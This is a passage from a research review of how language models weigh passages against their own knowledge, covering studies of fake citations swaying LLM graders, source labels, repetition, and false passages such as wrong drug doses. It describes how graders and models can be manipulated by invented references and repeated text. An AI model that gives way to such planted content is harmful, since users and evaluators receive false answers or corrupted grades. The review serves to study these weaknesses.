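Wan and colleagues told the models to use only the supplied text, to measure the effect of style rather than what the models already thought. That is sensible, but it makes the task resemble a reading-comprehension exercise, where the best strategy is to find the text that addresses the question most directly. *MillStone* objects that the ConflictingQA prompts may strongly bias the response. The models also had no way to answer that the evidence was split.

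Relevance is sometimes the right basis for choosing between pages. For example, one question asks whether coral snakes live in Africa. The Yes page says that Old World coral snakes do, while the No page describes where coral snakes live in the southern United States. The pages don't really contradict each other, so a model that follows the one about Africa has read them correctly.

MillStone also mentions a seemingly contrary finding by Aggarwal and colleagues that adding statistics and quotations to a page raised its rank in search tools that use language models. But according to Wan and colleagues, that study measured how much of a page's text appeared in a long answer, and a model can quote a page at length without accepting its conclusion.

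Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate each page's credibility from one to five. The ratings had little to do with which pages swayed the models, so a developer couldn't have used them to predict which pages would do so.

All five models date from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from 2025 or 2026. The result is good evidence that those early models largely ignored credible style when choosing between web pages, but it provides little evidence about current ones.

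### References in front of a grader

Much of the evidence that credible style sways models comes from a different task, in which one language model grades the answers of another. Developers often use models for this because human graders are slow and expensive. The grader either picks the better of two answers to a question or scores a single answer. Its verdicts may determine how a model ranks on a test or serve as the reward for training a new model. *Authority bias* is a grader's tendency to favour an answer because it cites an authority, whether or not that authority supports the answer or even exists. Sun and colleagues cite research on bias in these graders as the source of the earlier finding they set out to test.

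In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured authority bias and 11 other biases in language models used as graders. They had GPT-4-Turbo invent a book, a famous quotation or a web address to support an answer, then inserted it and asked the grader to choose again. Their *robustness rate* is the share of verdicts that stayed the same. Because graders' output is partly random, verdicts also change when the text being graded is the same, so the researchers measured that too.

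| Grader | Same verdict with no edit | Same verdict after a fake citation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

Fake citations clearly changed some graders' verdicts, but GPT-4-Turbo changed its verdict hardly more often than it would have without them. Invented web addresses had less effect than invented books and quotations. The citation test used only 150 questions, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

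The robustness rate doesn't record the direction of a change. A grader that switches to the answer with the fake citation gets the same score as one that detects the fake and switches away from that answer.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, recorded which way verdicts changed. They tested five models on four sets of answer pairs that Ye and colleagues had also drawn on, where people had already marked one answer as better. They attached statements of authority to the worse answer. On average, the models changed between 8% and 14% of their verdicts. Their accuracy rose by 8 percentage points on one set and moved by no more than 2 on the others, so the models dropped the worse answer at least about as often as they adopted it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a citation may prompt a model to check more carefully, which fits these results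 but is a guess.

The same trick worked much better on factual questions, where the models chose among ten options and the statement of authority supported a wrong one. Average accuracy fell from 61% to 47% in mathematics, 55% to 39% in chemistry, 68% to 51% in history and 77% to 66% in psychology.

Two of the five were *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer. This helped in some subjects and not in others, as a comparison of two models from the same company shows:

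| Subject | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94% → 91% | 60% → 33% |
| Chemistry | 91% → 78% | 51% → 20% |
| History | 69% → 52% | 67% → 49% |
| Psychology | 82% → 70% | 78% → 66% |

A model can check a mathematical answer by working it out, but it can't work out a historical fact that it doesn't know. Wang and colleagues read R1's reasoning on a chemistry question and concluded that the model deferred to the citation when it wasn't confident. Similarly, people in the planetarium experiments relied on the speaker's expertise mainly when they didn't know enough to judge for themselves.

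### Newer graders still fall for fake references

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three more recent graders on questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions. Another model rewrote the wrong answers to include invented citations, institution names and scholarly jargon, while the right answers stayed plain.

The graders chose the right answer between 51% and 79% of the time. Measuring how much the fake sources affected them would require each grader's score on the unedited answers. A second test in the same paper is a rough substitute. It used questions from the same collection but phrased the wrong answers confidently ("It is definitively established that...") and the right ones hesitantly.

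| Grader | Right answer chosen when the wrong one sounds confident | When the wrong one cites fake sources | Fake sources, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

The first column suggests that all three models could usually identify the right answer. If so, the fake sources and jargon lowered their accuracy by between 20 and 42 percentage points, while a confident tone had little effect. Gemma did about as well as random guessing.

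For the last column, the experimenters warned the grader about authority bias before it read the answers. This recovered a good part of the loss, but the experimenters knew which trick they were about to use. Someone running a grader in practice would have to guess which tricks to warn it about.

Labels can also change a grader's verdict when the text stays the same. According to *The Silent Judge* (2025), graders prefer answers labelled as the work of an expert, followed by those of an unspecified human, a language model and an unknown source, in that order. On LitBench, a collection of creative writing, swapping the "human" and "language model" labels shifted verdicts by 16% for GPT-4o and 22% for Gemini.

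### Preferring an answer is not the same as believing it

If a model used as a grader picks answers with references, that doesn't show that it treats their claims as true. Its task is to pick the better answer, and references often make an answer better. A teacher can likewise give an essay marks for its bibliography and still think its conclusion is wrong.

In an example from Ye and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chose between two answers to the question of whether extreme poverty has risen or fallen in recent decades. Both answers say it has fallen, so either choice endorses the same fact. The first discusses why people often think otherwise, and the second gives figures from the World Bank. GPT-3.5 preferred the first answer, but switched to the second when the researchers added an invented web address to it.

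Even the reason for the switch is unclear. Ye and colleagues write that the grader cited the fake reference as its justification. But the grader praised the answer for "citing specific statistics from the World Bank", and those statistics were there from the start. The switch might have been random, since this grader changes its verdict at random about 9% of the time.

Yin and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a model can prefer an answer it can identify as false. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review its verdicts for authority bias. This corrected only 28 of its 106 mistakes, whereas the advance warning corrected 62. In its reviews, the model typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim was false, but still found no bias, on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question.

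*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on 220,564 prompts that paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Citations of either kind raised the rate of hallucination (false or invented output). The increase was largest, between 3 and 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. If the models had simply believed any claim with a citation, the increase should have been largest for false claims, so a citation can evidently cause errors without making a model believe a false claim. Perhaps a model that detects a fake citation sometimes rejects the claim as well.

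Another limitation is that the graders' mistakes are evidence about credibility rather than plausibility. A fake reference makes an answer look more credible, but the claim is as plausible as before. To show that models favour plausible claims, an experiment would have to vary the claim itself and keep the references the same.

### Which source wins when two disagree

A named source is a simpler cue than a reference, because an experimenter can change the name and nothing else. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this in *Whose Facts Win?* with 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

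The researchers invented both the facts and the sources so that the models couldn't rely on their own knowledge. A typical prompt contains two tables about a fictional person named Sarah Kim. The tables agree on everything except her date of birth, which is October 1986 in one and August 1987 in the other. One table comes from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the other from a social media user with a name like @AthleticStub3286. The researchers made 7,440 such pairs. When they showed the pairs without sources, each model chose the altered value about half the time, as expected if both values were equally plausible.

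They measured how far the sources moved the model's answer:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources

Suppose a model gives 1986 a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 70% when the registry supplies the 1986 table and a social media user supplies the other, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the original 55% removes any bias the model has towards that date or the letter A. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because many of the models strongly favoured one position.

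All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one that said "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models overall ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall ranking held when the instructions and answer labels changed.

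Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. To test whether models were just favouring larger numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. Individual people's traits mattered much less. Most models slightly favoured academic titles, older people and women, although people judged men more credible in the human studies that Schuster and colleagues cite. Khurana and colleagues likewise found that the prestige of the publication venue and the author's background had a negligible effect.

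As with the web pages, models' answers about sources didn't always match their choices. Schuster and colleagues asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 pairs of source types. In 139 of the 195 combinations of model and pair, the stated preference favoured the same source type as the model's choices, but significantly more strongly. In 38, it favoured the other source type.

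A reader with two equally plausible tables and no other information might well decline to choose. When offered the option "Can't be answered", most models gave it well under half of their probability, with or without sources. But two of the Qwen models gave it more than half in one condition or the other, so models of this size can decline to choose.

The experiment measured the probability of the first answer token, so no model could reason before answering. All 13 models were also much less capable than the best ones available in 2026. And because the facts were invented, the name of the source was the only information the models had for choosing an answer. A source label may have much less influence when it conflicts with something the model learned in training.

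### Saying it twice

Preferring a government registry to an anonymous account seems reasonable, but the models' response when Schuster and colleagues repeated the weaker source does not. The researchers set one government table against a social media claim in three ways and measured how far the preference moved from its level without repetition.

| What the model saw against one government table | Average change in preference (points) |
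|---|---|
| Two social media users, each with a copy of the same table | 33.90 |
| One social media user, with the same table shown twice | 30.04 |
| Two social media users, both named above a single table | 6.17 |

In the first two cases all 13 models switched to the social media claim. In the third they stayed with the government.

The models responded to repetition in nearly the opposite way from how they should. In the Bayesian example, a second source counted only if it was independent. The models gave great weight to a copy of a table from the same user, but little to a second user's name above the same table. Almost all the effect seems to come from seeing the words again. The models even favoured repeated tables with no source over tables that had one.

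Similarly, a statement seems more accurate to people who have seen it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. Repetition is a practical problem for language models because search tools often return several pages that have copied the same text. Anyone who wants to spread a false claim can also publish it many times.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training worked better. They trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition in the government and social media case from 33.2 points to 7.2. They tested the training on only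 one model and only on tables, where deleting the duplicates would also have worked.

### The user against the database

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) use the term "authority bias" differently in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*. They examine which source a model follows in retrieval-augmented generation when the user pastes in a paragraph that contradicts the database search results.

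The test used Wikipedia passages that contained the answer to a question. Each was paired with a false version, made by replacing the answer. Another model then reworded the text so that the two versions weren't near-copies. In half of the test, the user supplied the false passage and the database supplied the true one, and in the other half they switched roles. The main measure was how often the tested model answered wrongly in each case.

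All six models went wrong more often when the false passage came from the user, up to three times as often. Reordering the passages made no significant difference.

"Authority" seems the wrong word for this preference, because the user claims no expertise and the user's passage looks no more credible than the other one. Developers train chat models to be helpful to the user, so a model might work from the user's paragraph without judging it more reliable. But when Schuster and colleagues labelled their two tables "User" and "AI Assistant", the larger models favoured the user and the smaller ones generally favoured the assistant, except for the Gemma models, which always favoured the user.

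Li and colleagues replaced the true answers in passages with false ones. The models gave the false answer more often when it was of the same kind as the true one, such as one place for another, than when it was of the wrong kind, such as "Saturday" as a boy's means of transport. This is the study's most useful result on plausibility, though it is almost a side issue there. The models also went wrong less often when the answer was a place or an organisation than when it was a number. Li and colleagues suggest that the rest of the passage can show that a place is false. For example, if "New York" replaces "Egypt", the deserts and pyramids no longer fit.

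When the passages in a prompt conflicted, plausible falsehoods misled these models more easily than absurd ones did. But the passages came from Wikipedia, and the models had probably learned some of the true answers in training, which might have helped them reject the absurd falsehoods. The six models were also old and mostly small, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-2.

The models were also poor at judging credibility. Li and colleagues asked five of them which of the two passages was more credible. When told who had supplied each passage, the models chose the true one between 49% and 59% of the time. Mistral chose it 74% of the time without that information and 58% with it.

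### Which cues have support

The two findings about references differ, and either the task or the age of the models could explain why. Wan and colleagues told 2023 models to answer a question using only two web pages. Yin and colleagues asked models from 2025 and 2026 which of two answers was better. No experiment has varied only the task or only the age of the models.

| Cue | Does it sway models? | Main evidence |
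|---|---|---|
| References on a web page | No, in 2023 models | Wan and colleagues |
| Fake references on a wrong answer to a factual question | Yes, when the model is grading | Wang and colleagues; Yin and colleagues |
| Fake references where the better answer is a matter of preference | Verdicts change, but in both directions | Ye and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Confident wording | Little or not at all | Wan and colleagues; Yin and colleagues |
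| Objective or technical wording | No, in 2023 models | Wan and colleagues |
| The name of a government agency or newspaper | Yes, consistently | Schuster and colleagues |
| Academic titles, prestige of the publication | Slightly or not at all | Schuster and colleagues; Khurana and colleagues |
| Direct relevance to the question | Yes, in 2023 models | Wan and colleagues |
| Repetition | Yes, enough to outweigh a better source | Schuster and colleagues |

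The evidence supports only part of the claim that models trust credible-looking text. It is strongest for institutional names and good for fake references when models act as graders, but there is almost none for tone. Two of the most powerful cues, relevance and repetition, have nothing to do with credibility.

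## What makes a model give up an answer it knows

Most of the experiments on credibility kept the model's prior knowledge from affecting its choice. When a passage contradicts that knowledge, it has to outweigh it to change the model's answer. Researchers have varied how coherent the passage is, how far its answer is from the truth, how confident the model is in its own answer, and who the claim is attributed to. Distance from the truth is the closest of these to plausibility, but much of the best-known evidence is about coherence.

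### Swapping a name in a real passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer is a name, date or number and found a passage that answers each one. They then made each passage false by replacing every mention of the answer with a different answer of the same type. One altered passage reads "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917". Given this passage, a model still answered that the US fought Germany in the First World War.

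Most of the tests used T5, an early Google model, which the researchers trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They counted only questions that it got right with the original passage, and summarised the results as a *memorisation ratio*:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + passage's answers)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times out of 100, the passage's answer 50 times and something else 30 times, its ratio is 20 ÷ 70, or 29%.

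A model trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, rarely gave the passage's answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a model trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. Larger models were more likely to give the original answer. On questions similar to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest.

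The models relied on memory mainly for familiar questions, although these figures are often cited as showing that they do so in general. On test questions whose answers never appeared in the training set, the standard model's ratio was only 1.5%. The ratio also depended on the training data. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to that data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

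### Having a model write the falsehood

Xie and colleagues suspected that swapped names were too easy to spot. One of their own swaps produced "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", where everything except "London" still fit Washington. ChatGPT named Washington D.C. as the capital, even though it was instructed to answer from the passage.

The researchers had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. They first asked each model a question, such as who is chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and had it write background for its answer (Demis Hassabis). They then changed the answer to another of the same type (Jeff Dean) and told ChatGPT to make up evidence for it. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped any question if a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since that suggested the model was unsure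 of its first answer.

Like T5, the models tended to keep their own answers when names were swapped, but they mostly abandoned them after reading passages written to support a different answer. When given two such passages and none supporting their own answer, ChatGPT kept its answer only 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%, excluding "uncertain" replies.

The same models behaved differently under the two methods, so the change of models since 2021 can't be the whole explanation. A passage with a swapped name contradicts itself as well as the model's memory. A passage written from scratch still contradicts the model's memory, but it is consistent with itself and can include invented evidence. For example, one such passage claims that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the French government's website and places the royal palace in Néma.

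Both methods replaced the answer with another of the same type, whether or not it was believable. Néma as the capital of France is no more plausible than Taiwan as America's enemy in 1917. Comparing the methods therefore shows the effect of coherence, mixed with some credibility from the invented sources, but reveals little about plausibility. There is one hint that plausibility mattered too. When Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model had resisted a written passage, most involved common sense that is hard to override or a passage that didn't directly contradict the model.

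A model was sometimes right to give up its answer. GPT-4, answering from memory, got 48.7% of the questions in one of the two test collections wrong, and the researchers kept those questions. In one example, the model named the wrong producer of the film *The Cardinal* from memory, and the passage gave the right one, Otto Preminger.

### The same claim in a sentence and in a paragraph

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran a broader test on 31 open models, from GPT-2 (2019) to the recent Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families. In the short version of each prompt, a bare false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", comes before the question. The long version replaces the statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborates the false claim. The 2,146 questions covered capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, authors and companies.

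All 31 models gave the passage's answer more often, with a median rise of 19 percentage points and a range of 1 to 57. This supports Xie and colleagues' finding across far more models, and again the claim's plausibility did not change.

Some of the rise might come from length alone. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this by inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the bare statement about a capital and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, this raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. Other large Pythia models responded in the same way. The effect was inconsistent in the other model families, and in one Ministral model the share fell by 39 points. Extra text therefore can't explain a rise in all 31 models, but it could explain much of the rise in Pythia.

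The researchers also didn't limit the comparison to answers that each model knew. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name any of the books' authors unaided, so they had no known answer to give up when they repeated the passage's answer.

The wording of the question had an even larger effect than the passage, so a figure for how often a model keeps to its own answer means little without the exact prompt. Qwen3-14B never kept to its own answer about capitals when asked a direct question, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with a sentence for it to complete, "Of course, the capital of...". All these prompts were raw text without the usual chat formatting, and the models had only ten tokens to answer, so they couldn't reason first.

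### Adding a passage on the model's side

Xie and colleagues also gave models evidence for both answers, so the passages contradicted each other and one of them contradicted the model's memory. The table shows the memorisation ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

| Model | Two passages against its answer | One for, two against | One for, one against |
|---|---|---|---|
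| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% |

A single passage supporting a model's own answer had a large effect. GPT-4 kept its answer half the time even when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that agrees with what one already thinks.

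Calling a model biased for keeping its own answer may be too harsh. If two equally good passages support opposite answers, they cancel out, and a reader should stay with whichever answer seemed more likely beforehand. By that standard, ChatGPT keeping its answer 43% of the time is odder than GPT-4 doing so 65% of the time. The order of the passages also affected some models. Llama-2-7B kept its own answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83% when it came last, while GPT-4's rate hardly changed.

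### How far the passage departs from the truth

Testing the effect of plausibility requires changing the claim. Longpre and colleagues made an early attempt by replacing the answer in a passage with one of the wrong type. In a passage about the gates of heaven, for example, they replaced Saint Peter with the United Nations as keeper of the keys. When a name replaced a date or number, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data.

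This result may reflect bad grammar as well as implausibility, because human graders found only 16% of these swaps fluent, compared with 84% of the same-type swaps. A model that rejected an absurd passage also didn't always keep its right answer. For example, a model correctly answered that the Spanish name "El Pollo Loco" means "The Crazy Chicken". When given an altered passage saying that it means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird".

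Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, altered answers by degrees, which is the closest thing to a dose-response curve for plausibility. They collected more than 1,200 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places, each with a passage containing the answer. Then they produced a series of false versions:

- They multiplied doses, records and figures in the news by ten factors, from 0.1 to 10.
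- They moved years backwards or forwards by up to a century, in steps of 20 years.
- They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically. Miami became Fort Lauderdale, then the invented city of Marisole, then "Miameme".

Six models from 2024 answered each question without a passage and then with one. The instructions told them to use the passage but didn't forbid them to use their own knowledge. The results below separate cases where only the model's first answer was right from cases where only the passage was right.

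| Model | Follows a wrong passage when its own answer was right | Follows a right passage when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

All six models followed correct passages much more often than false ones, so they weren't simply copying. But GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a false one in about six out of ten cases. Claude Opus did so about half as often, and accepted corrections just as often as GPT-4o.

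The further the altered answer was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. Wu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results and found a clear downward slope. The models that did best overall had a lower adoption rate to begin with, and that rate fell faster as the errors grew.

One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation in adults. The reference answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's unaided answer was 20 mg. It then read passages that gave five different doses:

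| Dose in the passage | Compared with the reference (30 mg) | Compared with GPT-4o's own answer (20 mg) | GPT-4o's answer after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 0.1 times | 0.15 times | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 times | 0.6 times | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | the same | 1.5 times | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10 times | 15 times | 20 mg |

GPT-4o accepted the true dose and rejected the most extreme ones, but it also accepted 45 mg, which is 50% above the reference maximum. Errors of that size are more likely than tenfold ones to appear in real documents, and they are harder to spot.

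GPT-4o rejected the 12 mg passage, even though 12 mg was closer to its own answer than 45 mg was. One possible reason is that the question asks for a *maximum*. A model that has learned of patients taking 20 mg has direct evidence against a limit of 12 mg but not against a limit of 45 mg. If so, a passage's plausibility depends on everything else the model knows about the drug, and the distance between the passage's dose and the model's own answer is only a rough measure of it. But there was only one reply for each dose, so chance could also explain the pattern.

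As with the Washington Monument, coherence is a possible confound. A large change to one number can clash with the rest of the passage, for instance if the text later mentions ordinary doses, so models may have rejected the extreme versions partly because the passages no longer made sense. The comical changes also made the original answers easy to guess. When GPT-4o read that a man was born in "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol, the correct city, although it had answered Kharkiv without the passage.

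Not all the reference answers were reliable. One published example gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, an average of about 728 km/h. GPT-4o accepted a time roughly ten times as long, which the test counts as an extreme falsehood even though it is closer to what a skater could do.

Despite these flaws, the slope is evidence that plausibility affects how much a model trusts a single passage that contradicts its memory. Li and colleagues also found that models adopted false answers of the right type more often than absurd ones. Neither experiment included the newest models.

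### How firmly the model holds its answer

Wu and colleagues also estimated each model's confidence from the probability it gave to the words of its unaided answer. They could do this only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, because the other models' probabilities weren't available. The more confident a model was in its answer, the less often it followed the passage. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, which means a model would follow the passage 8 to 36 percentage points less often when it gave its own answer a probability of 90% than when it gave it 10%.

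A model's confidence in its own answer is related to the plausibility of a rival answer, but they are different. If a model is 95% sure that boulders carved the grooves on Phobos, all other explanations share the remaining 5%. That confidence counts against both gravity and a dance party as explanations, but gravity is still the more plausible of the two.

A model can also be confident in a wrong answer. Llama-3 gave its answers about people's names an average probability of 77%, but only 16.5% of them were right. Wu and colleagues still found confidence useful for choosing between a model's original answer and the one it gave after reading a passage. They ranked the original answer's probability among the model's answers without a passage, and the new answer's probability among its answers with one. If the original ranked higher, they kept it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to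 75.4%, but it also made the model wrongly stick to its original answer more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

Another way to study firmness is to compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, asked Pythia models about real people and places and about invented ones. They measured how much a passage changed the probabilities of all possible answers:

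persuasion score = sum over all answers of: probability with the passage × ln(probability with the passage ÷ probability without it)

Suppose a model gives Ljubljana a 90% chance of being the capital of Slovenia and all other answers together 10%. If a passage changes these probabilities to 20% and 80%, the passage scores 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.36. A passage that changes nothing scores 0. The score doesn't show which way the probabilities moved, so *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of movement towards a chosen answer.

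The score, averaged over many passages, measures how easily a model is swayed about a particular subject. Pythia-6.9B was significantly harder to sway about real subjects than about invented ones for 73 of 122 kinds of open question, and for 61 of the 122 when the questions were yes-or-no. Du and colleagues found that adding "Definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive mainly on yes-or-no questions. On open questions, whether the passage mentioned the subject mattered most.

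Familiarity may matter less in models trained on more text. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models answered from memory noticeably more often for countries that people write about a lot. Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, did not. The researchers suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, though they had to estimate how often each country appeared in the training data.

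### Facts that can change

A reader can also consider whether a fact can change. A baseball player may have joined a new team since a model's training ended, but his birthplace can't have changed. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested whether models use this distinction.

One experiment used 2,380 facts from Wikidata that changed in 2025 and a similar number that don't change. A language model wrote a short passage for each. Some passages correctly reported a change, such as Juan Soto's move to the New York Mets. Others gave a false but plausible answer about a fixed fact, for example that Soto was born in Havana rather than Santo Domingo. The models being tested were instructed to evaluate the passage critically and decide whether to answer from it or from memory.

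| Model | Gives the false answer about a fixed fact | Gives the new, true answer about a changed fact |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 94.0% | 83.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 91.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 76.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 63.7% |

A model that used the distinction would have low figures in the middle column and high ones on the right. Only GPT-OSS-120B gave the true updates more often than false answers such as wrong birthplaces, and the difference was small. The two columns come from different questions, so small gaps mean little, but no model shows the large gap that using the distinction should produce.

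The models did not know all of these answers. Even GPT-OSS-120B got only 57% of the fixed facts right without a passage. However, Wallat and colleagues report that whether a model knew the original answer had little effect on how often it accepted the passage. This is hard to reconcile with the effect of confidence in *ClashEval*. The false answers here were all plausible, and a fluent, believable passage may outweigh even an answer the model is fairly confident in. This is only a guess, because the models and prompts also differed between the studies.

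GPT-OSS-120B almost never rejected a false passage by reasoning that the fact couldn't have changed, though it often accepted a true update by reasoning that the fact might have. When it read a false passage about a fixed fact, it noticed the conflict in 42.3% of its reasoning traces and recognised whether the fact could change in 79.0%, but it used that recognition to settle the conflict in only 3.5%. With true updates, it did so in 62.9%. Qwen3-8B usually failed earlier, noticing a conflict with the false passages in only 16.8% of traces.

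Telling the models today's date and their training cut-off, and asking them to consider whether the answer changes over time, helped them accept true updates but not reject false answers about fixed facts. GPT-OSS-20B gave the true update 71.6% of the time instead of 51.5%, but it also gave the false answer about fixed facts slightly more often, 62.7% instead of 58.6%.

Sun and colleagues' definition of plausibility doesn't cover whether a fact can change. Havana is a plausible birthplace for a baseball player, even though birthplaces don't change. But a fact that can change gives the model a reason to be dissatisfied with its old answer, which was the first of Posner and colleagues' conditions for giving up an idea. If a passage reports a trade, the model's memory of the player's team may simply be out of date. If it gives a different birthplace, either the model or the passage was wrong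 from the start.

### A named source against memory

Schuster and colleagues tested source labels on invented facts. Researchers can measure how much a label sways a model against what it already knows by keeping a false claim the same and changing only its stated source.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, attributed false claims to either Encyclopaedia Britannica or an anonymous Reddit post. One prompt begins "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, Infiniti QX was manufactured by Fiat" and ends with a question about who made the car. The correct answer is Nissan. They used only questions that Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B had answered correctly when the prompt didn't include a false claim.

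The researchers mainly measured how strongly each answer was represented in the model's internal activity while it reasoned, rather than which answer it finally gave. They copied the internal state at many points into a separate run of the same model, which turned it into words, and checked which answer came out. The score is the share of points that yielded the true answer minus the share that yielded the false one, so a positive score means the answer the model remembered came out more often.

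| What came before the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral sentence that mentions the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Both models responded to the source labels in the expected direction, but most of the change came from the claim itself, even though the models could have contradicted it from memory. Compared with giving no source, citing Britannica barely increased the claim's influence, and citing Reddit reduced it slightly.

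These scores are connected to how often a model answers wrongly, but they don't measure it. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues artificially strengthened the answer a model hadn't chosen, the model's preference shifted towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on trivia questions with the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. In seven of the eight, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers the models had gotten right. Some of that effect probably comes from the bare assertion, since attributing an assertion to Britannica added little to its effect. But the models also gave up correct answers more often when the wording suggested more authority, so the "verified source" label had some effect too.

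Any added sentence might distract a model, whatever it claims, so *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) used filler of similar length as a control. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and a version of it in Indian languages. A short statement added to the prompt said that an outside source had picked a particular wrong option, and the option stayed the same while the source changed. Four models were much less accurate when the source was an expert than when the prompt contained filler. The statement gave no reasons and nothing to verify, so the models weren't responding to a better argument.

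Deferring to a source may also be a separate habit from agreeing with the user. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, a wrong answer from the "verified source" generally misled models more than the same answer from a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The researchers then identified the pattern of activity associated with each kind of deference in the open models. Removing one pattern mainly reduced the corresponding kind of deference. Training a model not to defer to users may therefore do little to stop it from trusting a false document.

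## How plausibility changes answers in five kinds of task

Whether a model should repeat what a passage says depends on the task. Earlier experimenters gave their models many different instructions, so some of the differences between their results may come from the tasks rather than the models.

Sun and colleagues used the same questions and passages in five tasks that require memory and context to different degrees. In each task, they compared plausible contradictions of what the models already knew with implausible ones. Plausibility had a strong, consistent effect when the models had to ignore the passage, but a mixed effect when they had to follow it.

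### Making the passages

The questions came from ConflictingQA, Wan and colleagues' collection of disputed web questions, and from Hou and colleagues' collection of Wikipedia contradictions. Each question has at least two answers with real support, and each answer comes with a supporting passage.

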